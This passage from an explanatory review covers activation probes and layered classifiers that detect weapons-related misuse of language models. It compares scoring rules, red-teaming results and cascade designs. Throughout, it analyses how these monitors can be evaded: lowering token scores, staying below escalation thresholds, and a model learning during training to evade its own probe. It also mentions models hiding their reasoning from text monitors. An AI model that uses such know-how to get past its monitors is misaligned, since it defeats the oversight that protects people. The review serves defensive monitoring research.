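In chemistry, the choice of activations for the probe to read mattered more than the aggregation rule. Each layer of a model has an attention part and an MLP part, which add their outputs to a running total. Most earlier probes read this total, but reading the MLP outputs instead improved the new method's score by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma.

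### Where the explanation falls short

The Bio-Conv results only partly fit the keyword explanation. On Llama, the rolling-means attention probe scored 93.41% when the harmless texts were ordinary chats and 19.58% when they were conversations about biology, as would be expected if it reacts to biological terms. But the softmax probe, which also favours high scores, came closest to the new method on Bio-Conv. On Gemma it scored 73.14%, compared with 73.99% for the new method and 26.12% for the mean probe. If dependence on a few tokens were the whole problem, the mean probe should have done much better.

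He and colleagues also built a test for keyword reliance. They combined 64 alarming biological terms with innocent contexts such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections, and kept 448 prompts that a second model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. The new method was designed to reduce keyword reliance, but its gains over SWiM were modest, at 1.53 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen, and it came second on both models.

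The gains are smaller still on the general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues. He and colleagues report improvements over SWiM of 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3 points, and say that their method trails the best competitor by at most 1.4 points. The paper's results for the six individual datasets are less favourable. On average, the method does slightly worse than SWiM on Gemma, and it trails the attention probe by 2.4 to 4.4 points. The team suggests that the vaguer definition of "high-stakes" and the shorter texts leave less sustained evidence to detect.

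Better training data might help more than requiring evidence from many tokens. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. The main probes, trained to distinguish harmful requests from everyday instructions, caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the primary set of 70 pairs, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Three other types of probe blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. All of these probes took the maximum of each activation dimension separately across tokens, so the results don't show that single tokens caused the errors.

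Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs themselves reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, which is strong evidence that the activations contain the distinction. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of training data versus scoring rules, because these probes also used the last token instead of a maximum. Wording may explain part of their success, since a simple word-count classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955.

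Long professional conversations remain difficult under any of these rules, because requiring more evidence helps against one misleading word but not against a harmless text full of them. He and colleagues acknowledge that sustained technical discussion can produce a steady run of high scores that looks like malicious planning. Most of the probes in their comparison also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

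### Simpler rules in guard models

Some safety classifiers that are separate from the model they monitor already require evidence from more than one token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that checks a chatbot's response as it appears and, to prevent false alarms, flags it only if two consecutive tokens look unsafe.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) adopts the two-token rule but also lets a single token raise the alarm if it passes a higher threshold. Otherwise a very short harmful response might not contain enough tokens to be flagged. The designers of its English model required every candidate rule to be able to catch harmful responses of one to three tokens. A 16-token window can't do this unless it treats short texts differently. This limitation hardly matters for the long weapons conversations in the study by He and colleagues, but it would matter for a monitor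 that checks brief replies.

### The cost of needing several high scores

A rule that needs several high scores can fail when only some of them fall. With a maximum, one remaining high window still triggers the alarm. With a top-K mean, the low windows can pull the average below the threshold while other windows are still high. The smoothed score that He and colleagues use in operation has a milder form of this weakness. A second dangerous passage can still trigger the alarm by itself, but a passage with only scattered high scores may not.

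Fewer false alarms partly make up for this, because they let the developer lower the threshold, and an opponent must then reduce a harmful text's scores further to avoid an alarm. Whether the lower threshold outweighs the need for more high scores depends on how the opponent's changes affect the scores. He et al. tested against a "largely static threat model", and they expect that someone who knew how the probe works could try to weaken the consistent evidence it relies on. Their gains therefore apply to attacks that were not designed to evade this probe.

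## The view that no probe should guard a model alone

Every rule for combining token scores produces a single number, and anyone who finds a way to lower that number can evade the monitor. Supporters of layered monitoring expect that any probe can be evaded this way. They want to pair the probe with a detector that works differently, so that a text that evades one will probably trigger the other.

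The fullest example is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defence combines a linear probe with an external classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to judge conversations.

### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful texts, and either one can flag a text on its own. Out of 1,000 harmful texts, the first detector misses 100. If the second detector's errors are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and only 10 texts (1%) get past both. But if it misses the same 100 texts, the pair still misses 10%.

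Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If both detectors miss a share p of harmful texts, the share that gets past both is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of harmful texts, over five times as many as with independent errors. A weaker detector can therefore be the better one to add if its errors are independent of the first detector's. One that misses 30% of harmful texts would then bring the combined miss rate down to 3%.

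Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe missed 42.46% of disguised attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The share that would get past both depends on how much their misses overlap. If the errors were independent, about 8.8% of these attacks would get past both. If the probe missed everything that Flash missed, 20.65% would, and adding the probe to Flash would catch no extra attacks.

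Letting either detector raise the alarm also increases false alarms. Two detectors that each have an FPR of 1% can together flag up to 2% of harmless texts. A developer who can tolerate only 1% has to raise both thresholds, and each detector then misses more attacks.

### Training a probe for unfinished text

Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past it with attacks that were hard to recognise from the prompt or the response alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so the team turned to probes as a cheaper option.

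Their probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 at every layer, joins a token's activations into a single list, and computes one weighted sum. About 1.4% of the attacks in the team's test got through, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to judge the response as it appears. Two conversations might open with the same harmless discussion of laboratory equipment before one turns to making a weapon, so that entire conversation is labeled "harmful". If every position counted equally, training would push the scores for the opening up in one conversation and down in the other, and the probe would end up giving the harmless opening a 50% probability of harm.

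The team's softmax-weighted loss avoids this. (A loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) As in the previous section, mₜ is the average of the latest 16 token scores:

loss = Σ wₜ · ℓ(mₜ), with wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σ exp(mₛ/τ)

The term ℓ(mₜ) is the cross-entropy, which grows as the score at position t moves away from the exchange's label. As in the softmax rule, τ is a temperature, which the team set to 1.

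Suppose a harmful conversation opens with 100 positions that score −4 and later has ten that score 3. The first 100 together get less than 1% of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating them as harmless. Now suppose a harmless conversation has 100 positions at −4 and one at 3. That one position gets about 92% of the weight, so training pushes its score down hard.

This suits streaming text because a single score above the threshold stops the response. A brief false peak therefore stops a harmless response just as a long one would. Low scores early on don't matter as long as the score rises once the conversation turns harmful. The probe thus relies on peak scores, although averaging over 16 tokens limits the influence of any one token. In operation, the team uses an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

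The team also tried training on the highest score so far, which matches the alarm rule more closely. This worked less well, perhaps because each training step then adjusts only the highest-scoring position. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent safety papers, reports that removing either the smoothing or the softmax weights roughly triples the number of successful attacks.

### The test on 7,000 exchanges

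Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain weapons information. They fine-tuned the "small" classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the "extra-small" one from an internal model about a third its size. All three used the 0.1% WildChat threshold from the first section.

The probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one, while using a negligible fraction of the compute. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This is the weakness He and colleagues set out to fix. A threshold based on WildChat does little to reveal it, because most WildChat users aren't asking about biology or chemistry.

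The team then combined detectors in pairs by averaging their scores. The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

To explain the difference, the team calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair of detectors, which measures how similarly the two rank all the exchanges by score. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two external classifiers.

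That result isn't obvious, since the probe's training labels came from another classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had fine-tuned to do the same job. The team infers that the probe uses signals that complement those of the external classifiers. This is most likely because the probe's input is the guarded model's activations, while each external classifier processes the text with its own weights.

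The rank correlation is indirect evidence that the detectors' errors differ, though, because it covers all 7,000 exchanges and safety depends on the few that both detectors miss. Two detectors could rank the easy cases quite differently and still fail on the same hard ones. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence. The team chose the weights for each ensemble on the same exchanges it used to measure success, which inflates the result, but an equally weighted ensemble of the probe and the small classifier did nearly as well.

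A more serious limitation is that the attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody adapted them to this particular pair. If the red-teamers developed their attacks against Anthropic's earlier defences, which used external classifiers, the collection will contain more attacks that such classifiers tend to miss, and a probe will look unusually helpful. The team also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about the very long texts in the Gemini study.

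Some failures would affect both detectors no matter how differently they work. Both detectors learned from the same kind of training data, based on one written description of what counts as harmful. If that description leaves out a kind of request, both will probably let it through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could enable effective attacks, and even a perfect classifier can't help if the system doesn't run it properly.

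### The system that Anthropic built

In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system runs the external classifier as well, and the decision rests on a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Averaging the detectors' scores lets a low score from one cancel an alarm from the other, unlike a rule that lets either detector raise the alarm. Suppose the average gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and the alarm threshold is 0. A biologist's harmless question might get 2 from the probe, because of its vocabulary, and −3 from the classifier. The average is −0.25, so the question isn't flagged, as it would have been under the either-alarm rule. But a low probe score can also cancel a correct alarm. If the classifier gives a harmful exchange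 4 and the probe gives it −1, the average is 1.25 and the exchange is flagged. If the probe's score falls to −4, the average is −0.4 and the exchange isn't flagged.

In the month-long trial mentioned in the first section, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in an alarm.

The savings come almost entirely from the first stage. An earlier version of the cascade used an external classifier there too. That classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier version took 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43. A probe takes almost no compute, so the new version takes about 0.055, which is the eightfold reduction the team reports.

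These are the four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put through red-teaming:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
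| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, where the team scores each answer as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants could earn up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and discovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

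The final system has the lowest rate in the table, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it's the most robust. If its true rate matched that of the cascade of two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, a result this good would occur about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but a participant may spend thousands of attempts refining one idea, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

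The systems in the campaigns also guarded different models. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the questions and scoring criteria from earlier rounds to practise on. That help should have made those systems easier to break, so it counts slightly in their favour. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. Still, an eightfold saving with no sign of weaker protection is a strong result for a developer that has to screen every conversation.

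Paid volunteers may not be the strongest opponents either. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and much effort, did find attacks that worked across the target questions against the cascade of two external classifiers. Automation has improved since. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants together, based on a comparison with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. A test with 1,736 hours of human effort is therefore no longer the hardest Anthropic can set.

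### What the second stage never sees

In a cascade, the second detector never runs on a harmful text that scores below the escalation threshold, so it can't catch that text, however good it is. An ensemble that runs on all traffic doesn't have this weakness.

Suppose the first stage passes on 950 of 1,000 harmful texts, and the second-stage classifier would catch 900 if it read all 1,000. If the classifier would have missed the other 50 anyway, the cascade still catches 900. If it would have caught all 50, the cascade catches only 850. When the second stage makes the final decision, a cascade can't catch more than that stage would catch alone, and it does worst when the two detectors miss different texts. Diversity is the main argument for combining detectors, but in this kind of cascade it reduces the number of harmful texts caught.

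Anthropic's system partly avoids this problem by keeping the probe's score in the final decision, so the probe can help catch what the classifier misses in exchanges that reach the second stage. But a low probe score can prevent the classifier from running at all, in which case the classifier can't correct the probe's mistake. If the exchange is escalated anyway, the low score still pulls down the average used in the final decision.

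How much this matters depends on how hard it is to stay below the threshold. About 94.5% of real traffic does, so a harmful exchange has to score as low as the great majority of conversations, and it has to do so throughout the prompt and the response because the probe keeps scoring as the model writes. On the 7,000 exchanges, a cascade that combined the two scores let through fewer attacks than the small classifier did when it ran on every exchange, and it used a hundredth of the computation. The probe evidently sent most of the attacks that mattered in that collection on to the classifier. The result is less reassuring about attacks designed to keep the probe's score low.

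Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The system treats text as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one. Only text that scores in between goes to a language model, which makes the final decision. This saves computation, but the probe's most confident mistakes, including false alarms, go uncorrected. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the probe can't get an exchange refused without the classifier taking part.

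Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of texts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. A cascade of this kind could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that Anthropic's probe reads all layers and covers both prompts and responses about weapons, whereas Google's reads one middle layer and covers only prompts about cyberattacks. Neither study tests whether a model could learn during training to evade its own probe. That gap is particularly important for a cascade. Further training of the guarded model doesn't change an external classifier, which has its own weights and would still recognise the same harmful texts. But if the training lowers the probe's scores, the cascade may stop sending those texts to the classifier.

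### Running a second detector on everything

The direct remedy is to run both detectors on every exchange. Since 5.5% of traffic is escalated, this would take about 18 times as much second-stage computation, assuming that escalated exchanges are of ordinary length. On the table's scale, computation would rise from 3.5% to roughly 64%. That is a large increase, but the total is still less than that of the separate prompt and response classifiers Anthropic used before. A developer might reasonably accept this for the most dangerous subjects.

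Checking a random sample of the unescalated traffic would take less work, but it's a poor way to find rare attacks. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 10% of those. Only about one in a million of the exchanges it clears would be harmful, so the developer would have to recheck about a million of them to find one miss.

A newer option is to have the guarded model assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking for a safety assessment. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more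 tokens. The assessment follows every response, even when the probe score is low.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high-priority. These figures measure agreement with another detector, which is a sensible check on quality but a poor guide to what self-assessment adds, because a detector that always agreed with the stronger classifier would add nothing to it. Zhang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, reporting that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

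Self-assessment has limits too. Because it happens after Claude responds, it can help Anthropic find and stop a persistent abuser but can't block that response. Its errors may also be related to the errors Claude made in the conversation. For example, if a user has convinced Claude that a harmful project is legitimate, Claude may repeat that mistake when it assesses the conversation.

OpenAI also uses layered monitoring to catch its own models and agents misbehaving inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes at layer 0 and a model-based reviewer at layer 1, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people handling the response. The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

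Detectors that read activations may become more important in such systems as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model does this, a text-only monitor has less evidence of the model's hidden intentions, though it can still read a user's harmful request.

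Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement doesn't apply directly to the simpler linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but Anthropic doesn't let its probe decide alone either.

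## Whether the signal really sits in a few tokens

How easily someone could lower the scores of a text's high-scoring tokens depends on how many there are. Several 2026 studies provide evidence on this by running the same detection task with different aggregation rules. On short texts, most of the evidence suggests the signal is spread over many tokens, since reading the last token or averaging over the response usually worked at least as well as taking the maximum. But none of these studies tested requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and none counted how many tokens score high.

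### Peaks in the text and peaks in the probe

Even when the telling part of a text is only a few words long, like a one-line request inside a large program, the activations of later tokens can also reveal it, because the model carries information forward. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses this to detect deception. Each training pair contains the same unfinished fact twice, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. In this example the probe reads only 7 of 56 tokens, and those seven are identical in both versions. Any difference in their scores has to come from the earlier instruction, which the probe doesn't read.

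A probe trained using the maximum of its token scores can match the labels by giving only one activation a high score, even when many activations carry the information. A probe trained using the average score on the same activations might instead produce a long run of moderately high scores. A narrow peak can therefore result from how the scores were combined during training, in which case a developer might be able to widen it by retraining the probe.

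### Massive activations

Language models also produce extremely large activations that have nothing to do with harm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies these "massive activations", in which a few dimensions take values often several orders of magnitude above normal. They occur almost exclusively at the first token of a text and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. When the researchers put each vocabulary item of seven models in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations, regardless of meaning. The same items rarely did so later in a text.

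The first token behaves this way because it has no earlier tokens to draw on. The model's attention layers therefore transform it in the same way whatever follows, which moves it towards a direction that one or two early parts of the network amplify enormously. The resulting extreme values persist through the middle layers, where many probes read, until parts near the end of the network cancel them.

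A very large activation at the first token can ruin a carelessly built monitor. Suppose one dimension has a value of 3,000 at that token, and the probe gives the dimension a weight of 0.01. This adds 30 to the first token's score in every text. If all other scores stay below 10, the maximum will be about 30 for harmful and harmless texts alike, and the monitor can't tell them apart. If the monitor averages the scores instead, the same error adds 3 to the score of a ten-token text but only 0.03 to that of a 1,000-token text, so short texts look more harmful. Developers can avoid most of this error by excluding the first token and the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

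Lowering these values wouldn't help anyone hide a harmful request, because they depend on a token's position and type, not on what the text is about. Sun and colleagues found that the activations at such tokens are nearly identical after the model normalises them. The values also depend on the model's design. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step, the largest value fell from about 3,800 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better.

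Ordinary activations also differ greatly in size between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per dimension is about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The location of large activations is therefore a poor guide to where the harmful content is, and one has to look at the probe's scores instead.

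### Comparing the rules on short texts

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether detectors can recognise violations of written rules in 20 areas of regulation. Each text combines a rule with a scenario, such as a ninety-day limit on keeping personal data and a company that kept it for four hundred days. The weights of their own probe are the difference between the average activation for compliant texts and the average for violations.

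Sadeghi and Becker compared how well different aggregation rules tell true answers from false ones and positive Yelp reviews from negative ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a model's answers are unreliable. They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most doubtful ones are discarded. A PRR of 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible result.

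| Study | Task | Model | Measure | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Rule violations | Llama-3.2-1B | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.906 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.865 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | AUROC | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.868 |
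| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.890 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | AUROC | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.928 |
| Stacey and colleagues | Unreliable answers, familiar data | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged | PRR | 0.57 | 0.58 | – |
| Stacey and colleagues | Unreliable answers, new data | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged | PRR | 0.20 | 0.27 | – |

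The last token's activation is the only one that can draw on the whole text, so it works as a kind of summary. Its good results therefore don't mean that the final word itself carries the signal. The quality of the summary depends on where the text ends. When Sadhu and colleagues reordered their texts to end with the rule instead of the scenario, the AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.668. Even a random direction reaches about 0.71 on this data at its best layer.

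The mean seems to do badly mainly when it includes irrelevant tokens. Sadhu and colleagues got 0.853 by averaging over all tokens but 0.932 by averaging over the response tokens alone, which is close to the 0.952 they got from the last token. They also found that deleting the rule from the text didn't reduce accuracy, so the rule's tokens probably just added noise to the average. The texts were all under about 500 tokens, so irrelevant tokens can make a mean less accurate even in texts much shorter than those in the Gemini study.

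Stacey and colleagues saw a larger drop, from a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data when they averaged over the response to 0.33 when they included the prompt as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with formatting. Chat template markers made up 53% of the tokens in one training example about high-stakes situations and were identical in both classes, so the paper removes them.

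The most direct evidence that the signal is spread out is a baseline in which Stacey and colleagues read one random token from each response. On familiar data, this probe had a PRR of 0.42, well below the 0.58 for the average but far above chance. If only one token in twenty carried the signal, a random token would miss it 95% of the time, and the probe should have done much worse. However, two of the three datasets in this comparison have short answers, where a random token is never far from the important one.

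On new data, the random token (PRR 0.22) did about as well as the last token (0.20), and the average did best (0.27). The last token did worse than the average only under the larger of two shifts. When the training data included a mix of other datasets, some for the same task, the last token had a PRR of about 0.31, compared with 0.29 for the average. When all the training data came from a different task, it had 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the average and 0.20 for the random token. A probe fitted to the ends of answers may learn patterns in how its training answers end that may not carry over to another task. Averaging over the response would reduce the effect of those patterns.

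### Why the maximum did badly

In the study by Sadeghi and Becker, the maximum did significantly worse than the last token in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.043 to 0.101. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the comparison puts the maximum at a disadvantage, so the result is weaker evidence against peak-based monitors than it first appears.

The probe's weights were calculated from last-token activations only. The maximum score was found by applying those weights to every token and keeping the highest result. But activations in the middle of a text differ in average and spread from those at the end, so the weights may give meaningless scores there.

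Suppose a probe fitted this way separates texts perfectly at the last token, scoring it 2 in texts that have the property and −2 in texts that don't. Suppose it also gives every comma a score of 5, because its training data contained no activations from commas. The maximum is then 5 for every text with a comma, whether or not the text has the property. Fitting the probe on all positions would have lowered the commas' scores. In the Gemini study, training a probe with ordinary attention and then switching to maxima similarly caused a large number of false alarms.

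The mean didn't have this disadvantage, because Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the weights from averaged activations before testing it. They also tested the maximum with those recalculated weights, and it never did better than the last token. This is some evidence against the maximum, but using an average over positions isn't the same as training on each position. Sadeghi and Becker didn't fit the weights on tokens from all positions or train with the maximum itself, either of which would have been a fair test.

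In the compliance audit, the probe that used the maximum scored 0.885, slightly worse than a classifier that only counts words (0.896). This result is also hard to interpret because the probe probably takes the maximum of each activation dimension before scoring. If so, the result is weak evidence about token scores. Massive activations could also interfere with this kind of maximum, because in any dimension where the extreme value is positive, the first token would supply the maximum for almost every text.

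### A case where the maximum did well

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested probes on sentences from company reports and news articles. For each of three topics (environmental, social and governance), human experts had labelled 2,000 sentences by whether they concerned that topic. Reading the last token worked best for environmental sentences (95.1% accuracy), while taking the maximum over tokens worked best for social sentences (92.2%) and governance sentences (86.4%).

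These results only weakly favor the maximum. On governance, Llama-3.1-8B reached 86.4% with the maximum and 86.0% with the rule that had done best on the validation sentences, and the lower figure alone has an uncertainty of ±1.6 points. This maximum also combines activations before scoring, so it need not reflect a peak at any one token. Each text is a single sentence, so the mean includes little irrelevant material.

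In a follow-up test in the same study, Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic, and checked whether the probe's score rose with that number. Depending on the topic and model, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93 with the mean, and between 0.61 and 0.89 with whichever rule had the best validation accuracy. The mean is the better choice for measuring how much of a report deals with the environment, but a single harmful sentence should be enough to set off a misuse monitor.

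### How much the choice of tokens matters

For some tasks, it barely matters which tokens the probe uses. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They varied the honest and deceptive instructions used in training, the facts the model was made to state, the layer, and the tokens. The token options included the first five of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, and only the chat template's markers.

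The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 0.3%. If the AUROC varied between probes with a standard deviation of 0.10, a 0.6% share of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

This fits the idea that a deceptive instruction affects the whole response, so that five tokens reveal about as much as fifty. But the experiment varied only which tokens to use, not how to combine their scores, so it doesn't compare the mean with the maximum. A factor's share of the variance also depends on how widely the researchers varied it. If they had tried only two similar instructions, the instructions would have explained much less of the variance, and the choice of tokens would have explained a larger share.

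### Different tasks, different answers

The signal seems most spread out when the property belongs to a whole response or situation, as with truthfulness, sentiment and instructed deception. The same is true of the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues studied, where taking the maximum score did badly too. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt for sentiment because a reviewer's opinion shows throughout the review. For such properties, lowering the scores of a few tokens would probably leave plenty of evidence in the others, if the monitor uses it.

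Whether the average or the maximum over tokens is better for detecting wrong answers may depend on the answers' length. Stacey and colleagues found the average most robust, but their comparison left out the maximum and included many short answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* found the maximum best for detecting made-up facts in long answers, where one invented date may sit among many correct statements.

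The clearest case for using peak scores is still a short harmful request in a very long text. Reading only the last token isn't a safe alternative there. Sadhu and colleagues report that their last-token probe performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.46, on another benchmark whose cases are typically longer than the stretch of text the probe could read. Averaging scores fails on long texts, but this shows only that the harmful passage is a tiny part of the whole, not that the signal within that passage sits in a few tokens. A 100-token request could contain one high-scoring token or eighty.

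Comparing AUROCs can't show which of these is true, because a rule can succeed with very different patterns of scores. A ten-token text with one score of 20 and nine of 0 has the same mean as a text with ten scores of 2. A text whose highest score is 8 has the same maximum whether one token or fifty reach it. EleutherAI's measurements of how widely attention probes spread their weight are better evidence, but a token can have a high weight and a low score.

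The missing evidence is a count of how many tokens in each detected harmful text score above the threshold, and how many separate passages they form. A developer could make this count with the threshold set at a false positive rate of 1%. The low end of the distribution matters more than the middle. Suppose a monitor catches 1,000 harmful texts with a median of 40 high-scoring tokens per text. If 100 of those texts have only one such token, the median won't show that their detection depends on a single score.

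The count would take almost no extra compute, because a probe that scores every token already produces the numbers. Repeating it for probes trained with different rules on the same texts would also help show whether narrow peaks come from the texts or from the training. If a probe trained with the maximum finds one high-scoring token where a probe trained with rolling means finds thirty, the text contained more signal than the first probe was using.

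## How many token scores must fall before the alarm fails

One can calculate how well each aggregation rule would still detect harmful texts if some of their high token scores fell, even without knowing how many high-scoring tokens real harmful texts contain. Suppose that the scores of harmless tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful text follows the same pattern, except that a few of its tokens score higher by a fixed amount. A token raised by 6, for example, scores 6 on average and usually between 5 and 7.

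### The threshold for a maximum

A harmless text of n tokens avoids an alarm only if every token scores below the threshold t. The probability of this is Φ(t)ⁿ, where Φ(t) is the chance that one standard normal score is below t. For an FPR of 1%, this probability has to be 0.99:

Φ(t)ⁿ = 0.99, so 1 − Φ(t) = 1 − 0.99^(1/n)

*Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (Li and Fithian, 2020) gives this formula as the Šidák correction. For 1,000 tokens, it sets the threshold t at 4.26, which about one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds. The threshold is 3.72 for 100 tokens and 5.61 for a million.

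The alarm threshold rises slowly with text length, but if it stayed at 4.26, a harmless million-token text would have only a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 0.004%, of avoiding an alarm. That is a far steeper rise in false alarms than in the Gemini study.

The threshold for the mean falls as texts get longer, because random variation averages out. The mean of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the threshold is 2.33/√n, or 0.074 for 1,000 tokens.

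### Losing peaks and lowering them

In a 1,000-token text with five tokens raised by 6, each of the five has a 4.1% chance of scoring below 4.26. A monitor that uses the maximum score misses the text only if all five do, which happens about once in eight million texts. The mean score rises by 30/1,000 = 0.03, less than half the increase needed to reach its alarm threshold, so a monitor that uses the mean catches the text about 8% of the time.

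If four of the five peaks drop back to the ordinary level, the maximum still catches 95.9% of such texts. If all five fall by half, to 3, it catches only 42.6% (or 42.0%, counting only alarms that the five tokens cause), even though halving takes 15 points off the text's total score and losing four peaks takes off 24. The mean depends on that total, so it catches more texts after the halving (3.2%) than after the loss of four peaks (1.6%).

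These are the detection rates at three lengths, with the threshold set for an FPR of 1% at each:

| Tokens | Maximum, five raised by 6 | Maximum, one raised by 6 | Maximum, five raised by 3 | Mean, five raised by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95.9% | 42.6% | 8.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 65.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

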